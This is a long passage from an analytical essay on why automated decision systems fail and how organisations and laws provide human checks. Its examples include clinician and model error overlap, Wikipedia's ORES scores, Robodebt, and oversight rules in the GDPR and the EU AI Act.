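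The checklist may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's log, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, participants saw a green tick beside it. A safety monitor that receives the main system's faulty data has the same problem. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces.

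With only 12 people, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for the time saved in catching errors includes zero. A larger study might find a real improvement, but the result is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's speed or confidence as evidence that a review works.

### Do clinicians and language models make the same mistakes?

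A human reviewer is most useful if people and software get different cases wrong. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written medical cases. The physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. That favours having a doctor, rather than a second model, check a model's output. But people and software may still share many errors on some tasks. In breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

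Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and the model then works from the same information. Evaluators compare both with a reference standard that they have chosen in advance. The paper illustrates the audit with invented results for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
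|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), but both are wrong in 15. By the false-agreement formula, a correlation of only about 0.1 is enough to double the overlap. The clinician would still have caught 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%, compared with about 90% if the errors had been independent.

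In the paper's example, a hospital would reject the model if shared errors exceeded 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Shared errors are rare, so measuring them precisely takes a large audit. Even a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the review after every major update to the model.

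The share of the model's errors that clinicians catch is easier to estimate, and it may be more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are a good check. With the invented results, 1,000 cases would put that share between roughly 70% and 87%. The audit measures how well clinicians do when they judge first, so Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating it with clinicians who are using the model. If they catch far fewer errors then, the hospital should have them record their own diagnosis before they see the model's answer.

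## Whether the cause is technical or a matter of perspective

Before a hospital can count the errors its doctors and software share, someone has to define what an error is. A bad definition would spoil even a careful audit.

Researchers disagree about how many failures begin with the choices people make before a system runs about what it measures, for whom, and what counts as an error. On the technical view, a system fails because of a defect that engineers can find and remove, so an agency that takes this view should pay for more testing and better models. If the problem is instead the perspective behind those early choices, developers could test for years without finding it, because they would be testing against their own assumptions.

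### The technical argument

Failures usually have causes that somebody can name. Banerjee (2020), in *AI Failures*, attributes them to things that designers leave out, things that they get wrong, and systems that misinterpret their input. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, looked for causes in real cases. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into four groups:

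- impossible tasks, such as judging from a photograph whether someone is a criminal
- engineering failures, such as an unsuitable design, careless implementation or a missing safety feature
- failures after deployment, for instance when people use a system in ways its designers did not expect
- communication failures, where a seller exaggerates what a product can do.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes their table of causes.

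Raji and colleagues complain that people debating AI ethics often don't ask whether a product works. Audits of hiring software, for example, tend to check whether it selects enough people from each group, and rarely whether it picks good employees. If it doesn't, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm. They also think vendors will find it harder to dismiss evidence that a product doesn't work than a complaint that it is unfair.

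One of their cases supports this well. In 2011 Idaho set out to build an algorithm to limit how much Medicaid assistance people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could receive. Some people's allowances suddenly fell, and when the American Civil Liberties Union asked how they had been calculated, the state said the method was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. The developers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and had derived the formula from the rest. Any competent statistician would have objected, whatever their views on disability policy.

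The technical argument also relies on defects becoming rarer. A single invented test case could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas, and some recent language models guess far less often than their predecessors did. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, applies the point to government agencies. He writes that hallucination rates have been falling steadily and should be compared with how often human officials make incorrect statements, which is "probably higher than people expect".

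He adds that software can be easier to correct than a workforce. If an appeal overturns a decision by one biased official among thousands, that official may keep deciding other cases the same way, whereas a ruling that makes an agency fix its algorithm improves every later decision.

### How far better engineering goes

The 283 cases can't show how often the cause is technical, because Raji and colleagues looked for failures of the technology and set aside failures in the organisations around it. Their category of engineering failures also covers much more than bugs. It includes choosing what a model should predict and which kind of error it should avoid, choices they describe as normative.

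An English test scandal in Britain illustrates the difference. In 2014 a BBC investigation found that some international students had sent other people to sit their English exams. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office started cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" results without first getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence. Experts later gave estimates of the method's error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. If those figures describe the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS misclassified between about 340 and 10,000 tests.

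Better voice recognition would have reduced that number. But no voice recognition is perfect, so somebody had to decide how many honest students it was acceptable to accuse in order to catch one more cheat. If every choice a developer makes counts as engineering, the remedy for a bad choice is engineering by definition, but that doesn't mean engineers are the right people to make the choice.

Better models also can't supply data that doesn't exist. Raji and colleagues call predictive policing practically impossible because accurate records of when and where all crimes occur will never exist. Police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. A more powerful model would predict those records more accurately, but not necessarily crime itself.

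The number of errors can grow even as the error rate falls. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year, although some people had predicted that newer models would fabricate fewer. This growth doesn't show that the models were getting worse. If people ask a million legal questions and 10% of the answers contain an invented case, there are 100,000 bad answers. If the rate falls to 2% while use grows to ten million questions, there are 200,000. For a judge deciding how much time to spend checking citations, the total matters more than the rate.

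Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch these errors. They inserted mistakes into 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and gave the excerpts to five models. GPT-5, which could look things up over several steps, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its alerts were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but some of the difficulty comes from limited access to information. Many court decisions are in commercial databases, so a checker without a subscription may be unable to tell an invented case from a real one it can't open.

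An average error rate can also hide differences between models that matter to the user. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) compared four models on 510 contracts. The models got the content wrong at similar rates, between 50.9% and 56.5%, in the clauses they correctly detected. They differed far more in which clauses they detected.

| Model | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses missed | Overall accuracy in detecting clauses |
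|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 89.0% |

Llama is the most accurate overall, but a lawyer looking for a hidden liability before her client buys a company should prefer Gemini, because Llama misses four times as many clauses. More testing would measure these rates more precisely, but she would still have to decide which rate matters for her purpose.

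Results can also vary widely with the test. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 leading models. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the test conditions changed. An agency should therefore want evidence that errors have become rarer on its own cases.

### Comparing software with people

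Caputo's comparison with human error is fair, since the alternative to flawed software is usually an official who also makes mistakes. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes a lack of studies that compare AI and human performance on legal tasks, and argues that evaluations should record how AI errors differ from human ones as well as how often they occur. A representative of organisations that provide free legal help said that AI tools differ from humans in being "confidently wrong" and in being seen as more reliable.

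If people trust software more than officials, it could make fewer errors and still leave more of them uncorrected. Suppose officials decide 100,000 cases and get 5,000 wrong, and 30% of the people affected appeal and win, leaving 3,500 wrong decisions. Software gets only 4,000 wrong, but its letters look so authoritative that just 10% of the people affected appeal and win, leaving 3,600. These numbers are invented, and real ones might favour the software. But an agency that compares only the 5,000 with the 4,000 ignores how many errors are corrected on appeal.

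Caputo's point about correction also has two sides. Different officials make different mistakes, so a woman whom one official wrongly refuses may succeed with another. Software will probably refuse her every time until somebody changes it. A single ruling can lead to a correction for everyone, but only if the agency applies it beyond that one case. In Robodebt, the department accepted the tribunal's ruling on one debt but kept averaging other people's incomes.

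### The perspective argument

People who blame perspective usually argue along these lines:

1. Before a system runs, somebody decides what it will measure and what will count as an error.
2. Tests based on that decision reveal only errors of that kind.
3. A second system based on the same decision has the same gap.
4. Finding the other errors therefore requires a check from a different standpoint.

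The health score that predicted patients' costs fits this argument closely, because taking a different standpoint meant measuring something other than costs. An auditor with a completely different background from the developers' would still have found nothing wrong if she had looked only at costs. People affected by a system are often valuable reviewers because they know things its developers don't, such as that their pay varies from one fortnight to the next.

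In *Five AI Fails* (2021), MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, recommends judging an AI system by its effect on people before its accuracy or efficiency. Its example is facial recognition for the police. Developers may try to make the software as accurate as possible, but people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may object to it even if it never makes a mistake, because they expect the police to use it to watch them. An accuracy test can't detect that harm, because it occurs even when every match is correct. MITRE suggests treating these communities as customers and giving them a vote on what counts as success.

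Tests of legal AI may have a similar gap. People without a lawyer often describe their problems in everyday words and start from popular misconceptions about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that models may invent answers more often for these users, and that the worst outcome would be a model that accepts the mistaken premise and builds on it. The paper presents this as a plausible risk but does not measure it, and a benchmark with questions only in proper legal language could not measure it.

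### Abstraction errors

Computer scientists make problems manageable by ignoring most of the details, a practice they call abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers who try to make algorithms fair often ignore too much. In their view, fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court with its judges and procedures, so calling the software alone fair is an abstraction error. The paper describes five traps that lead to this error.

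The framing trap is the failure to consider the whole system that produces an outcome. A pretrial risk tool outputs a score, but a judge decides whether to release the defendant. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups, and its developer certifies that it treats them equally. If judges follow all of these recommendations for the first group but only half for the second, they detain 30% of the first group and 15% of the second. Defendants in the first group are then twice as likely to be in jail, even though the developer's figures are accurate.

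The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't suit. Selbst and colleagues cite an anthropologist's study of French electrical equipment, which failed in West Africa partly because its designers hadn't considered how villages would share a generator or pay for power. Applying OxRec's Swedish weights to Dutch suspects is a similar mistake, although ordinary statistical tests revealed much of that problem.

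The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition of fairness as the whole concept. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a lifting test, the ratio is 70%, which is low enough to call for scrutiny. A program could easily calculate that ratio, but whether the test is legal also depends on whether the job requires lifting and whether the employer refused an equally effective test that would exclude fewer women.

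A new tool can also change the institution that adopts it, which is called the ripple effect trap. Courts punish people for at least seven reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and confining dangerous people. A risk score measures only danger, so judges who see it every day may gradually give the other reasons less weight. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology. Developers who start with the software never consider whether to build it.

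These arguments show that software can pass its tests while the institution using it treats people badly. They are less useful for estimating how often that happens, because Selbst and colleagues reason from examples and don't count cases.

The third premise of the perspective argument has clearer support, because researchers have measured how often different AI models share errors. In Barry's (2025) *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, Paul McDonagh-Smith of MIT Sloan describes the danger as "an echo chamber, machines confidently agreeing on the same mistake". He considers the problem epistemic rather than technical, but it seems to be both. Two models may make the same mistake because they learned from the same flawed data, and engineers can measure that and sometimes reduce it. If they make the same mistake because both companies decided to predict cost, a better model won't fix it.

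### Objections to the perspective argument

Some failures were plain bugs. The probation service's own specification was enough to find OxRec's swapped formulas, and no new perspective was needed. The argument about perspective therefore applies only to errors that a system's specification permits. A failure is technical if a competent tester who knew only the specification could find it. If the software would pass all her tests and still harm people, the problem lies in the choices behind the specification.

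Another objection is that people with different standpoints disagree, and somebody still has to decide. ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS, for example, reached opposite conclusions from different standpoints. Selbst and colleagues accept that mathematics can't settle such disputes. They argue that which errors matter most should depend on the context. An employer can tolerate some false positives when screening CVs, because an interview follows, whereas in criminal justice a false positive may keep someone locked up. They also warn that powerful groups often decide when a debate is over.

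Defenders of the perspective argument can reply that the conflict exists whether or not anybody discusses it, and that software without a second standpoint settles it silently. Caputo calls this "value laundering" when it lets officials present a political choice as a technical result. He wants agencies to state on the official record how they chose which error rates to tolerate. He also doubts that technical systems, however capable they become, can legitimately settle trade-offs such as privacy against security. I think this reply works, but it concedes a good deal, because a new standpoint can reveal that a choice exists without showing which option is right.

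The most serious objection is that "perspective" can explain any failure after it happens. Uber's self-driving car was programmed to recognise pedestrians in or near a crosswalk but not people who crossed elsewhere. MITRE attributes this to developers failing to consider how people behave in different places. Raji and colleagues attribute a fatal Uber crash to missing safety features, such as an alert when the driver isn't paying attention. Both explanations are reasonable, and they are compatible. If every missing feature counts as a missing perspective, no evidence could disprove the argument, and engineers can't use it to decide what to check next.

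The best reply is to make the claim specific before looking at the evidence. Somebody who suspects a gap should name the missing measurement, say which errors it would reveal, and then collect it. The study of the health-cost score did roughly this, and predicting cost would have looked harmless if Black and White patients with the same score had turned out to be equally ill. Gijs van Dijck's warning that OxRec's neighbourhood score might stand in for ethnicity was also specific enough to test, though the probation service didn't test it for years.

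General checklists are less convincing. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the five traps into questions for developers, such as whether a technology will give more weight to values that can be counted and less to those that cannot. These questions might help a conscientious team find a real problem, but a team in a hurry can answer "no" to all of them, and nobody could prove it wrong.

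### Designing for dissent

Organisations can also try to make disagreement more likely. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, borrow ideas from organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They propose showing the same output to several people in different contexts, including people with different roles, skills and opinions, so that someone is more likely to report a problem. In a hospital, each member of a patient's care team might review the software's diagnosis alone before the team discusses it.

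They also recommend listening to the people closest to the work, who are often junior. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was one of these people. She objected to Robodebt but had no power to stop a letter.

Kaur and colleagues don't test their proposal, but simple arithmetic shows its benefit and its drawback. Suppose each of five reviewers notices 30% of wrong decisions. If they notice different ones independently, at least one of them will object to 83% of the wrong decisions (1 − 0.7⁵). If they all think alike, they will notice the same 30%. But if each reviewer also objects to 5% of correct decisions, independent reviewers will delay 23% of the correct decisions (1 − 0.95⁵). In a batch of 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, the independent group would catch about 42 errors and delay about 215 correct decisions. The paper's condition that deliberation must be easy is therefore very important,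 because the agency will soon stop inviting objections if nobody resolves those 257 disputed decisions quickly.

There is little direct experimental evidence on whether a varied group of reviewers finds more errors than an equally skilled group of similar people. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, recruiting programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, so people with different backgrounds may still make the same mistakes.

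*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the support reviewers received rather than the reviewers themselves. Participants had to identify which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One group saw conventional explanations of the AI's answer. The other used "Evaluative AI", which helps people weigh possible answers instead of justifying a single recommendation. In the 150 trials per group where the AI was wrong, participants chose the right provision 74% of the time with the evaluative design and 46% of the time with conventional explanations.

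That large difference suggests that people catch more errors when they have to consider alternatives, but it doesn't show that reviewers with different backgrounds would catch more. All the participants were also looking for the correct legal provision, so the experiment could not reveal harms that the law doesn't cover.

### How Wikipedia's editors contested its scores

Wikipedia is a detailed example of outsiders checking a scoring system. Its edits appear immediately, and volunteers called patrollers look for damage afterwards. Halfaker and Geiger (2020) estimate that reading all 290,000 daily edits across its language versions would take 483 hours a day, even at ten edits a minute. A service called ORES estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, so that patrollers could read the most suspicious ones first. At one setting, it cut the number of English edits they had to read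 by nearly 90% and still caught 75% of the damaging ones. Only about a fifth of the edits it flagged were damaging, so patrollers still had to use their own judgement.

Halfaker led the team that built ORES at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. The team published the code and training data, and anybody could request a score. Users could also change one fact about an edit and see how the score changed. In one example, the model gave an edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if a registered user had made it, and 8.8% if an anonymous user had. A claimant who could do this with a benefit calculation could see which fact had produced the debt.

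On Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could report good edits that ORES had wrongly flagged. Within hours they were sorting the mistakes by type, and one group involved the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian. The developers had put it on a list of informal words because vandals often type laughter into articles. The team removed it from the Italian list and the model improved. A test could have caught this simple bug, but the people writing the tests were unlikely to think of a problem that any Italian reader could see at once.

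Editors also complained that ORES was biased against anonymous users. The team rescored a set of test edits as if anonymous users had made them all, and the model flagged nearly every edit as damaging, including the good ones. On the original data, it had seemed to separate good edits from bad ones fairly well, so the bias editors had noticed was hardly visible in the usual test. Engineers largely solved the problem by switching to a different statistical method.

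The Basque case is harder to explain as a technical defect. A volunteer there helped build a model that rated the quality of articles. After a year of use, the volunteer noticed that it gave too much weight to category links, which sort articles by subject, and asked the team to remove them from the model. The new model scored slightly worse on the team's statistical tests, but editors said it matched their idea of quality better. If they were right, the test scores had partly reflected something the editors didn't value. A few editors' impressions are weak evidence, though, and people tend to like a change they asked for.

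Dutch editors objected to their model before it existed. They doubted that an algorithm could measure the qualities they cared about, and they didn't want one based on English Wikipedia's standards. They agreed to a trial once they learned that the model would use their own quality scale and that each editor could choose whether to see its ratings.

Spanish Wikipedia had the most serious failure. A volunteer wrote a bot called PatruBOT that automatically reversed any edit with an ORES score above a set threshold. The threshold was too low, so the unchecked bot reversed many good edits. Confused editors complained to the ORES team, which had not known the bot existed. The Spanish editors collected examples of its mistakes on a public page and agreed it should stop, and an administrator blocked its account. Another bot, with a higher threshold, later took over the work.

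In most organisations, the same managers and engineers choose what to predict, label the data, build the model, check it and decide how to use the scores. With ORES, different people could do each job, which Halfaker and Geiger call decoupling. They link this to feminist standpoint theory, which rejects the idea of a single "view from nowhere", and contrast it with COMPAS, where control over these decisions is much more concentrated.

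ORES was only partly open. The team had to approve every model, and it never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers, so it could not have met heavy demand. The people who contested the scores were mostly experienced editors with free time. New and anonymous users, whose edits the software was more likely to misjudge, had less influence. The evidence consists of case studies by people involved in the project, with no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors a closed team would have found by itself.

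This kind of check is also easier on Wikipedia than at a welfare agency. Wikipedia's edits are public and easy to restore, while benefit records are private and a late payment can cause someone to lose their home. An agency could still publish its formula and let claimants and their advisers try it with different inputs. A Robodebt recipient could then have entered what she earned in each fortnight and seen the debt disappear. But she would also have needed an administrator willing and able to switch the program off, as the Spanish editors had.

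## Why organisations leave checks out, and what the law requires

The Spanish editors could stop PatruBOT because an administrator had the power to block it. Many organisations that run automated decision systems give nobody that power, even when they know what can go wrong.

On the design argument, an organisation's choice to leave outputs unchecked is the real cause of the harm, whatever the defect was. All software fails sometimes, and so do the people who specify it, so whether an error reaches somebody depends on what checks the output before it takes effect.

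The design argument differs from the claim about perspective, which concerns risks that an organisation fails to see. An organisation can also see a risk and leave it unchecked. The Dutch probation service heard about OxRec's errors in July 2025 and kept using the tool for another seven months. A more varied group of reviewers would have made little difference, because the service already knew about the problem. The argument about perspective is still needed, because a hospital could have checked every health score against patients' actual costs and still approved the scores that understated how ill Black patients were.

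Stated loosely, the design argument is true of every failure, because no check stopped the error before it reached a person. To say something useful, a critic has to name a check that the organisation could have run at the time, and show that it would probably have caught the error and been worth its cost. This is easy for the Boeing 737 MAX, which already had a second sensor on board, but harder for a chatbot that answers questions about policies nobody has written down.

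Organisations may also leave checks out without choosing to. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to refuse. It cites a survey in which 82% of organisations found AI agents running that nobody had approved, though the figure is rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. If nobody approved an agent, nobody decided against checking it either, so a search for the person who left out the check may find no one. The organisation is still responsible, because it could have required approval.

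### What goes when the front-line staff go

Organisations can lose checks they never thought of as checks. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the "three lines of defence" that many companies use to manage risk. The first line is the part of the business that serves customers. The second is a risk and compliance department, which advises on the rules and monitors whether staff follow them. The third is internal audit, which reports directly to the board.

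Suppose an insurer replaces its claims handlers with a model. Its managers now have to explain their aims to developers who may know little about insurance, and do so precisely enough for software. The compliance department may be unable to read the rules the model has learned. Auditors could once ask a handler why she had refused a claim, but now they may find no record of a reason. All three lines of defence (management, compliance and audit) remain, but each is less able to notice mistakes.

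The insurer may also receive fewer complaints. Customers who get an absurd refusal from a person often object immediately. Caetano and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to object to a machine because they doubt that objecting will change anything. Managers could easily take the lack of complaints as a sign that customers are satisfied.

The savings from automating decisions usually come from employing fewer staff. Robodebt, for example, was cheap largely because it skipped the evidence-gathering that officials used to do. Putting a reviewer back on every case would therefore reduce the savings that the software was bought to achieve.

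### Who pays for an error

An organisation has less reason to prevent an error if somebody else suffers from it. US hospitals and pharmacies use a system called NarxCare to find patients who hide an opioid addiction by getting drugs from several doctors. According to a media report that Caetano and colleagues cite, even buying medicine for a chronically ill pet may affect a patient's score. If the system wrongly flags a patient and a doctor refuses pain relief as a result, the patient suffers, but the hospital may lose nothing.

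In an invented example, a benefit agency is deciding whether to add human review to software that makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2,000 wrong. On average, each wrong decision costs the person affected €1,500 and costs the agency €100 in complaints and corrections. Human review would cost €8 a decision and catch 70% of the errors. It would also needlessly delay 3% of the correct decisions, costing each person who waits €100.

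| Yearly effect of adding the check | Agency | People affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | −€800,000 | – | −€800,000 |
| 1,400 errors caught | +€140,000 | +€2,100,000 | +€2,240,000 |
| 2,940 correct decisions delayed | – | −€294,000 | −€294,000 |
| Net | −€660,000 | +€1,806,000 | +€1,146,000 |

The check is clearly worthwhile overall, but the agency would lose €660,000 a year by adding it. The agency would break even only if each wrong decision cost it about €571 (€800,000 ÷ 1,400), for instance because more people appealed and won compensation.

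By the same numbers, this check would do more harm than good if the software got fewer than about 1% of decisions wrong. The check would still cost €800,000 and delay almost 3,000 people.

Reviewing only the refusals might be better. Suppose the decisions include 20,000 refusals that contain 1,600 of the errors. The review would cost €160,000 and catch 1,120 errors. The total gain would rise to almost €1.6 million, and the agency's loss would shrink to €48,000. Wrong approvals would still get through, and the agency might later demand repayment.

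All of this depends on the agency's own estimates. Caetano and colleagues concluded from discussions with risk and compliance practitioners that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever they have discretion. An agency that estimated its error rate at 0.8% instead of 2% could show on paper that it needed no reviewers.

Unchecked software may also be better than the process it replaced. Suppose the agency's staff used to take eight weeks over each application and got 4% wrong, while the software decides the same day and gets 2% wrong. Switching it off until somebody designs a check would leave people waiting for their rent money and double the number of errors. Caetano and colleagues accept that human decisions are often biased and inconsistent, and that an organisation that doesn't measure this may be "in the dark" about the quality of those decisions.

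That is a strong argument for using the software but a weaker one for leaving it unchecked, because the agency could use it and still review its refusals. Where delay is dangerous, the agency could pay first and review afterwards. The average error rate also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. If the old mistakes were scattered and the new ones all fall on people with irregular pay, those people may be worse off even though the total number of mistakes has halved.

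Bad publicity can make errors more expensive for the organisation. In 2018 two researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported that face recognition from IBM and Microsoft was least accurate for women of colour. A follow-up study a year later found that the gaps had narrowed. It also found much larger gaps in Amazon's system, which the first study had not covered, though Amazon disputed this. The follow-up study attributed the difference to public pressure. That is plausible, but when the first results came out, IBM and Microsoft said they were already preparing more accurate versions.

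### Building, checking and stopping

When one company builds a system and another uses it, each can leave the checking to the other. The vendor may tell customers in its manual that they must review every output, while the customer assumes that the vendor has validated the product. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar split at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Different groups have the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. Outside evaluators can examine systems and issue warnings, but they have no authority to stop anything.

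One proposal would give evaluators the power to halt certain actions and make them independent of the company they check. Its test of independence is who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. Enron, by contrast, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions, and Andersen signed the accounts. A doctor employed by an insurer to review denials would fail this test on pay alone.

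Giving a regulator formal powers is not enough either. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Someone also has to tell the person with the power that there is a problem. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, gives two reasons why this often fails. Approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the evidence behind it, so managers come to depend on whoever, or whatever, prepared the draft. Dissent is also risky. Niu retells a story from the Qin court in ancient China, where the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. In a modern office, the risk is more likely to be a damaged reputation, but staff will still stop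 reporting problems if speaking up does them more harm than it does good.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024. Those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suggests that such administrations may absorb their errors internally, where the public can't see them. But they may make fewer errors, and we can't tell which explanation is right from counts of public incidents.

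Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older arrangements that let somebody object. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. For about four centuries, the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against every candidate for sainthood. John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983 and then canonised more saints than the popes of the previous five centuries combined. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that output rises when nobody can object. The example gives this conclusion limited support, because a pope who wanted more saints already had a reason to weaken the office.

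Some of these arrangements would work badly for benefit agencies. Ports once held ships offshore for forty days because nobody could tell what they carried, but a claimant can't wait that long for food money. The cord is a better model, because a compliance officer who could pause a batch of debt letters would delay the agency's income without delaying anyone's benefit.

To tell a real arrangement from one on paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask organisations to publish four things:

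- the name of a person with authority over the decision
- the date when the arrangement took effect
- a number that outsiders can measure
- a stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may result from either careful supervision or poor work earlier.

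The paper acknowledges that naming individuals can lead them to avoid difficult cases. A surgeon can keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and a benefits officer who is blamed for every wrong payment may start to refuse doubtful claims. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge people on whether they considered the evidence and answered the warnings, not on how the decision turned out. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review. The paper describes its historical examples as "principles, not proof".

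### Article 22 of the GDPR

Legislators can make human review compulsory even where it costs the organisation more than it saves. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

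Under these rules, a decision is no longer "solely" automated if a reviewer takes part before it takes effect. Article 22 then doesn't apply, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 itself doesn't specify how long a review should take or how many errors it should catch.

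The other reviewer provides an external check after the decision, but only if somebody asks. This doesn't help people who don't know they can ask.

The SCHUFA judgment covers cases where one company produces a score and another uses it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have denied making one, and the bank usually could not have explained the score. The court avoided this by treating the score itself as a decision when the lender draws strongly on it, but it did not define how strongly. The rule may not cover a lender that gives real weight to other facts about the applicant, and an applicant can hardly tell from a refusal letter how much the score counted.

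Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then welcomed an early compromise text among the member states, which appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks on the final text can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The 2018 wording remains the law until Parliament and the member states agree.

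### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations in the UK may now make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits, closer to the old rule, apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

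The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, which should make it harder to claim that an official who always follows a score is meaningfully involved. But the Act doesn't set a minimum for what the official must read or know, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. For most people, the main change is that the organisation no longer needs one of three narrow exceptions before it automates a decision, and the person affected has to ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

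### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that assesses creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or job applicants. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

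- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop it safely.

Another article will require the organisation that uses the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Few laws describe what a reviewer needs in such detail. But Article 14 requires only that overseers can intervene, not that anyone reviews each output before it takes effect. A benefit agency could comply by having a well-trained supervisor and a stop button, without reviewing individual refusals. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't necessarily prevent it.

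Article 14 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which makes this a full internal check. However, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

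None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

| Type of system | Date on which Article 14 starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit, benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
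| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Older private-sector systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14, and would have a reason to avoid improving it.

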